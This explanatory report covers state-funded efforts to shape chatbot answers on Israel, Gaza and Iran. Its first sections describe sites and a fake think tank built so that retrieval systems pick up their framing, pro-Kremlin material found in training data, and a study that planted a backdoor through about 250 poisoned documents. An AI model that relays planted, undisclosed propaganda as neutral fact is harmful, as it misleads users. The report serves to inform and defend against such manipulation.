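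A website can affect what a chatbot writes in two ways, the first of which is through training. Developers train a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and patterns in that text shape the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A web page published after training ends can't change those parameters. It has to get into the training data for a later model, where other writing on the subject can dilute its influence.

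The second way is retrieval, which happens while the user waits. The chatbot turns the question into one or more web searches and receives a ranked list of pages. It splits the pages into passages and selects the few that best match the question. Many systems do this by converting the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choosing the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system gives the model those passages and the question, and the model writes an answer, often with links. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so if another user words the question differently, the search may return other pages and the site may have no effect.

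A page within a chatbot's reach will affect its answer only if the chatbot runs a search, the search engine ranks the page highly, and the model relies on it rather than on other passages, some of which may contradict it. Marketers call the work of improving these odds generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting pages to the top of Google's results.

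Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) interpreted the contract's odd clause as a plan to create training data. The contractors later described something closer to retrieval. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team built nine websites with the help of Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests. They made a simulated AI platform and tested whether it picked up their pages. It was most likely to use text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, called it a "misconception" that anyone can persuade an AI system directly. He said the aim was to make the client's facts "eligible" for an answer.

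The two routes can overlap, since a page put online for retrieval can also end up in training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use. It also found signs that language models had absorbed some of that material. These findings make the training route plausible for Israel's sites too, but they don't show that text from those sites influenced any model.

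The sites have names like PaxPoint, FactSignal and Allyvia. Sludge (2026) reported that they were publishing articles in support of the Iran war within days of its start in February 2026. One article presented the bombing of Iran's interior ministry as an advance for human rights, and others linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party. An article on Gaza claimed that most journalists there had ties to terrorist organisations. Most of the sites had only a few hundred human visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

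Reports of the price vary because the contract grew. It was worth $6 million at first, plus $3 million for advertising. By April 2026 Israel had paid $9 million and renewed the arrangement. In July Drop Site News put the contract at $46.5 million. That money also pays for advertising and social media work, so only part of it goes to influencing chatbots.

Parscale confirmed the purpose of the sites to the Washington Examiner for its article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, and defended the work as transparent. His defense has some merit. American law requires agents of foreign governments to register and label their material, and each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson counted roughly 100 filings by the firm. In the Stoic campaign,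 by contrast, journalists needed leaks and exposed code to identify the operator and the client.

But the notice is at the bottom of a web page, so someone who gets the site's content through a chatbot may never see it. Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from PaxPoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not.

### The Hanover Institute

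A second project, which Parscale's firm did not run, went further in imitating an independent source. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared online in early August 2026, presenting itself as an American research organisation. Between August 6 and 14 it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Seventy-three of them came out in two days, and none named an author.

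Porath (2026), in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, traced the contracts behind the site. Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, had hired Havas's German arm, which hired Piro, a New York media company. The site at first claimed to have no outside funding. A notice at the foot of its pages named Piro, Havas and the Israeli agency. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found two invoices in Piro's filings, for $900,000 and $100,000, which probably explains why some reports gave only the smaller figure.

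Almost every headline was a question that someone might type into a chatbot. For example, Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict and that there have been "zero trials and zero convictions". A retrieval system can easily match a passage that repeats the user's question and then gives a short, numerical answer, and a model can easily summarise it. This opening is also slanted, because it answers a question about what happened in Gaza with a count of finished court cases, which take years.

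The site also included an llms.txt file, which makes its text easier for language models to read. Piro had built the site with Res, a service that helps clients get chatbots to cite them. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour statistics and strong citations, and that Hanover's articles had both. Hanover claimed to rely on peer-reviewed research, but it frequently cited the Israeli military. Its charts and bibliographies were meant to appeal to language models, much as Team Jorge gave its avatars phone numbers and Amazon accounts because platforms checked for them.

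The writing was much less careful. 404 Media tested three articles with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified the body of each as entirely AI-written. Hanover's article on food supplies to Gaza contained the sentence "The reframe is the denominator."

Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that Israel had hired the company to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation. The sources were often real, but that didn't guarantee that the conclusions were fair, and the institute was made up.

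### Whether the chatbots' answers changed

Published tests of whether chatbots cite Parscale's sites have produced different results. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its sites but declined to provide data. Axios then asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. Three months later, Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source. Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data concluded that the campaign was working.

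Drop Site News also cited an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a "backdoor" in models of every size tested. The study is weak support for the case against Parscale, because the backdoor made models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing their answers on a subject about which people have written millions of pages.

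The evidence on Hanover is just as mixed. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) says Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* attributes those tests to Piro, which would mean the contractor was reporting its own success. When Novara put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used Hanover as a source.

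All of these results could be accurate, because what a chatbot retrieves depends on the wording of the question, the product and the day. They show that chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but not how often or whether the citations change the answers. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, for example. Finding out would require asking the same questions many times, with the sites available and with them blocked, and comparing the answers, which none of these tests did.

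Israeli officials seem less impressed than the contractors. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), published on August 27, presented the Hanover project to English readers as a strategy that might shape chatbot answers. Wullman's Hebrew article the same day called the effort a failure in its headline and reported that official sources admitted spending millions with unimpressive results so far.

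## Real evidence dismissed as fake

Calling a real photograph fake is easier than making an invented source look real, as the Hanover Institute's operators tried to do.

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron set out the idea of the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Most of the harms they listed arise when someone believes a fabricated recording, but this one involves a genuine recording. The public has learned from news stories and awareness campaigns that a convincing video may be false. Someone incriminated by a real video can therefore call it a deepfake, without having to make a fake or prove anything, and the audience can't easily rule that out.

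Chesney and Citron predicted that the liar's dividend would grow with "success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". If so, warnings about fakes make false denials more credible. They also expected people to use the excuse selectively, against evidence that contradicts their beliefs. They doubted that detection software would soon be good enough to settle arguments about what is real.

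### Whether crying fake works

Political scientists tested the central claim in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American respondents. Each respondent either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, respondents then saw either no response or a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. Some statements said that nobody can tell what is true anymore, while others blamed the politician's opponents.

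Claiming that a written report was fake raised support for the politician by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, it also cut the share of respondents who opposed the politician from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Claiming that a video was fake produced no significant gain in three of four tests. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8 percent of respondents had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021. This result fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the United States had also just held an election, and partisan feeling may explain the result equally well.

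The remaining experiment compared a claim of fakery with an apology and a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology but not measurably better than the denial, so part of the dividend may be what politicians have always gained by denying things. A fact-check eliminated the gain in the one experiment that included one.

These respondents judged remarks by politicians who had left office, and they did so before anyone could generate realistic video in minutes. In a war, many viewers have already taken a side, and the people who call real evidence fake often have no connection to the event and may sincerely believe what they are saying.

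### The infant photographs of October 2023

On October 12, 2023, the Israeli prime minister's office posted three photographs of dead infants on X to answer critics who were accusing Israel of propaganda. The day before, a government spokesman had spoken of decapitated babies at Kfar Aza, a kibbutz that Hamas had attacked, and President Biden had said he had seen pictures. Both governments later said they could not confirm the story.

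Jackson Hinkle, an American commentator and critic of Israel, replied with a screenshot from AI or Not, a free online detector, which had classified one of the photographs as AI-generated. His post had more than 22 million impressions when the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, wrote about the affair in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)*. A post showing the opposite result from the same detector had 156,000. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan then posted a version with a puppy in place of the infant and presented it as the original. That version, made to discredit the real photograph, was the only manipulated picture in the dispute.

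Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor, told 404 Media that the photograph showed no sign of AI. A table leg and a screw had clean, regular shapes, which image generators in 2023 often got wrong, and the shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and a gurney were all consistent with a single light from above. His own detection software also classified the photograph as real. But Farid could not say what it showed, and said that only a coroner could. His finding rebutted the claim that AI had made the image but did not confirm the story about decapitation, though many people online treated the two questions as one.

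ADL found that X's Community Notes supported the claim of AI generation on some posts and refuted it on others. Poynter reported that a note wrongly called a graphic image from the war AI-generated and later disappeared. Sam Gregory, head of WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, told Poynter that his organisation was frequently seeing people dismiss real content by claiming it was AI.

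Other denials didn't involve AI. When officials released photographs of bloodstained floors and beds in Israeli homes, conspiracy theorists said that Israel had staged the scenes, according to ADL. Some people cited Haaretz to support their denials. Czopek (2023), in *Haaretz rebuts claims about its reporting on Israeli casualties*, reported that a viral Instagram post claimed a Haaretz investigation had found discrepancies in the October 7 death toll, and that the newspaper called such claims "blatant lies".

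### Why detectors make mistakes

Developers build a detector by training a model on many real and AI-generated images to tell them apart. The model scores an image using statistical patterns in its pixels and has no information about whether the event shown took place. After a photograph is shrunk, compressed, cropped or blurred, its pixels may no longer resemble those of the real images in the training set, so its score can change even though the scene is the same.

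This probably happened with the infant photograph. ADL's researchers got "AI" when they ran the copy from the prime minister's account through AI or Not, and "human" when they ran a copy from Google's image search. According to a Community Note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), a blurred-out label in the picture caused the "AI" result, and the result changed when someone removed the blur.

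Farid put the accuracy of such tools at 90 percent at best. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 war pictures are AI-generated and that a detector is right 90 percent of the time about both real and AI-generated pictures. It will catch 45 of the fakes but also flag 95 real pictures, so about two-thirds of the pictures it flags will be real. In October 2023, AI images were still rare compared with old footage, so an "AI" label was weak evidence even from a good detector.

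Newer detectors still make these errors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. The tools wrongly flagged a photograph in 10 of 75 results, or 13 percent. ScamAI made six of the errors, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made none, but they were the worst at catching photographs that NewsGuard had altered with AI to change their meaning. Sightengine caught only 5 of 15, while AI or Not caught them all. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the products, but the results suggest the usual trade-off, in which a tool that rarely flags real pictures misses more fakes.

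NewsGuard also used AI tools to brighten the photographs and blur their backgrounds. The detectors flagged between 27 and 93 percent of these versions. Flagging such a picture is technically correct, since AI edited it, but a reader who sees "AI-generated" will probably conclude that the event never happened.

Benjakob uses AI in his own reporting, though he first dismissed it as a "hype cycle". The tools he showed Indicator transcribe interviews in Hebrew and English, search his screenshots and sort company records, but none of them detects fakes.

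### Gazawood and "Pallywood"

The most persistent accusation against images from Gaza, that they are staged, is older than generative AI. Richard Landes, an American historian of the Middle Ages, coined "Pallywood", from "Palestine" and "Hollywood", for what he considered staged Palestinian suffering. His main example was France 2's footage of the death of a boy, Muhammad al-Durrah, beside his father in Gaza on September 30, 2000. France 2 and its correspondent Charles Enderlin sued one of their accusers for libel and won after a long legal battle.

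An X account named Gazawood revived the charge in November 2023. *Gazawood* (Métézeau, Benzaquen and Falez, 2025), an investigation for Forbidden Stories and its partners, reported that FakeReporter and the Israeli outlet The Seventh Eye had traced the account to Idan Knochen, who writes fantasy novels for young readers. Knochen confirmed this and referred the reporters to Landes, who said he was trying to coordinate a project with the people behind the account. By then it had more than 70,000 followers. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) later gave a figure of over 90,000 in a piece also titled *Gazawood*.

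FakeReporter fact-checked the 731 "debunking" posts that Gazawood published between December 25, 2023, and August 25, 2024, and judged 42 of them, or 5.75 percent, to be legitimate. Ghassan Mattar, a researcher there, said the others treated some odd detail in a video as proof of fakery. Gazawood's posts claimed, for example, that dead babies were dolls, or pointed to people smiling among the ruins. One post showed a hospital scene with a cameraman and a boom operator. The scene came from a Palestinian television drama, and the account later deleted the post. After Israel killed the Al Jazeera reporter Hossam Shabat in March 2025, the account suggested that he had staged his own death, although videos showed his body and his funeral.

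Landes called the 5.75 percent figure "an extraordinarily severe standard" and conceded only that the account might have "over-interpreted" some cases. He has a point, because Métézeau and colleagues don't say what made a post legitimate, and a post can fail to prove staging without being demonstrably false. But even if FakeReporter wrongly rejected 324 posts, only half of the total would be sound. Publicly accusing a grieving family of acting also requires better evidence than an odd detail.

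FakeReporter found that mentions of "Pallywood" on X rose by 5,838 percent between October 7, 2023, and July 15, 2024. The starting number is unstated, and the total includes mentions by critics of the term as well as by believers.

AI-generated fakes have since been used to support the old charge. Al-Khatib (2025) reports in *Exploiting an Ai-Generated Image To Recycle the "Pallywood" Narrative* that in October 2025 an account called "Hamas Atrocities" used an AI-generated image posted by a pro-Palestinian account to argue that the al-Durrah footage was fake as well. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, has pointed out that AI fakes need no actors or staging. It is right that such fakes about Gaza circulate, but they have no bearing on whether the al-Durrah footage, filmed in 2000, is real.

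### Grok's wrong captions

In the summer of 2025, as photographs of starving children in Gaza spread around the world, X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, where the pictures came from. Grok identified a girl begging for food in one of them as a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on August 10, 2014. DW found that Abdel Kareem Hana, an Associated Press photographer, had taken the picture in Gaza City on July 26, 2025. When Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a malnourished two-year-old and his mother, Grok placed them in Yemen in 2016. Users repeated its answers under the posts, and many used them to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than journalists reported.

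A third photograph, by Omar al-Qattaa of AFP, showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, whose weight had fallen from 25 to 9 kilograms, according to her mother. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl photographed in 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had shared the picture, was accused of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually corrected its answer, but gave other users the same wrong one the next day.

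People could dismiss these pictures without calling them deepfakes, because a false answer of "Yemen, 2018" sounded just like a fact-checker's correction. Fact-checkers had spent two years correctly explaining that people were passing off old footage from other countries as new.

A chatbot that accepts pictures converts them into numbers and then writes a likely answer, much as it does with text. When shown a new picture of an emaciated child in her mother's arms, it can easily give the name and date from a similar, widely published photograph of a starving child in Yemen, in the same confident tone it would use for a correct caption. Correcting it changes the text of that conversation but not the model, so the next user may get the same wrong answer. A reverse image search instead looks for other copies of the same picture, which can lead to the agency's own page, with the photographer's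 name and the date.

Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Political bias therefore isn't needed to explain these errors. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist whom AFP interviewed, may still be right in saying that Grok has strong biases in line with the politics of its owner, Elon Musk.

### Netanyahu's proof of life

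During the Iran war of 2026, rumours that an Iranian missile had killed Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu were already spreading when he gave a press conference on March 12. In one blurry frame of the video, the bulge of his palm looked like a sixth finger. Users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu must be dead, and Grok's replies also cited the finger as evidence.

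On March 15 he posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee and held up both hands. Grok called this video a deepfake too, in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026). Users circulated a result from Hive scoring it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. Another video followed the next day, and a Community Note called it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger.

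The evidence that the café video is genuine is very strong. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves to a video of the same room from September 2025. GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but they established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics claimed. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reports that WITNESS sent the video to three independent teams, none of which found significant evidence of manipulation.

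The soft background probably caused Hive's score. WITNESS's experts thought someone had filmed the video in a phone's portrait mode, while Blachez and colleagues suspected a filter or light edit. Hive made this confident mistake even though it was one of the two detectors that correctly identified every authentic photograph as real in NewsGuard's test a few weeks later.

The six-finger claim is the best evidence for Chesney and Citron's prediction about education. People had learned that AI gets hands wrong and applied the rule to a real hand, although, as Chopra noted, the best generators had largely stopped making that error. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute told The Jerusalem Report that crude AI videos create "a false feeling of literacy". Tal Hagin, an analyst who spoke to Chowdhury, observed that when someone disproved one clue, the sceptics moved on to another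 without reconsidering.

In other respects the case fits the original argument less well. Netanyahu was not trying to escape blame for anything in the video, and the people who called it fake did not appear in it. It is also unclear how many people believed them. A monitoring company counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times across six platforms in nine days, but the total presumably includes people who were mocking or correcting the rumour. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the episode showed that the risk "cuts both ways". Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) notes that an Israeli-backed campaign had used AI videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government.

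On February 28, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed schoolgirls. Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled, on grounds such as the lighting being "too good", as Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS explained in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). The girls' families could not respond by filming another video, as a prime minister can. An official Iranian account made matters worse by posting a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated.

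Alimardani thinks technical standards for recording a picture's origin and edits could eventually help, by giving genuine images a history others can check. But most phones don't sign pictures when they take them, and most platforms don't show users the signature. For now, human rights groups work with WITNESS to authenticate their footage before anyone challenges it.
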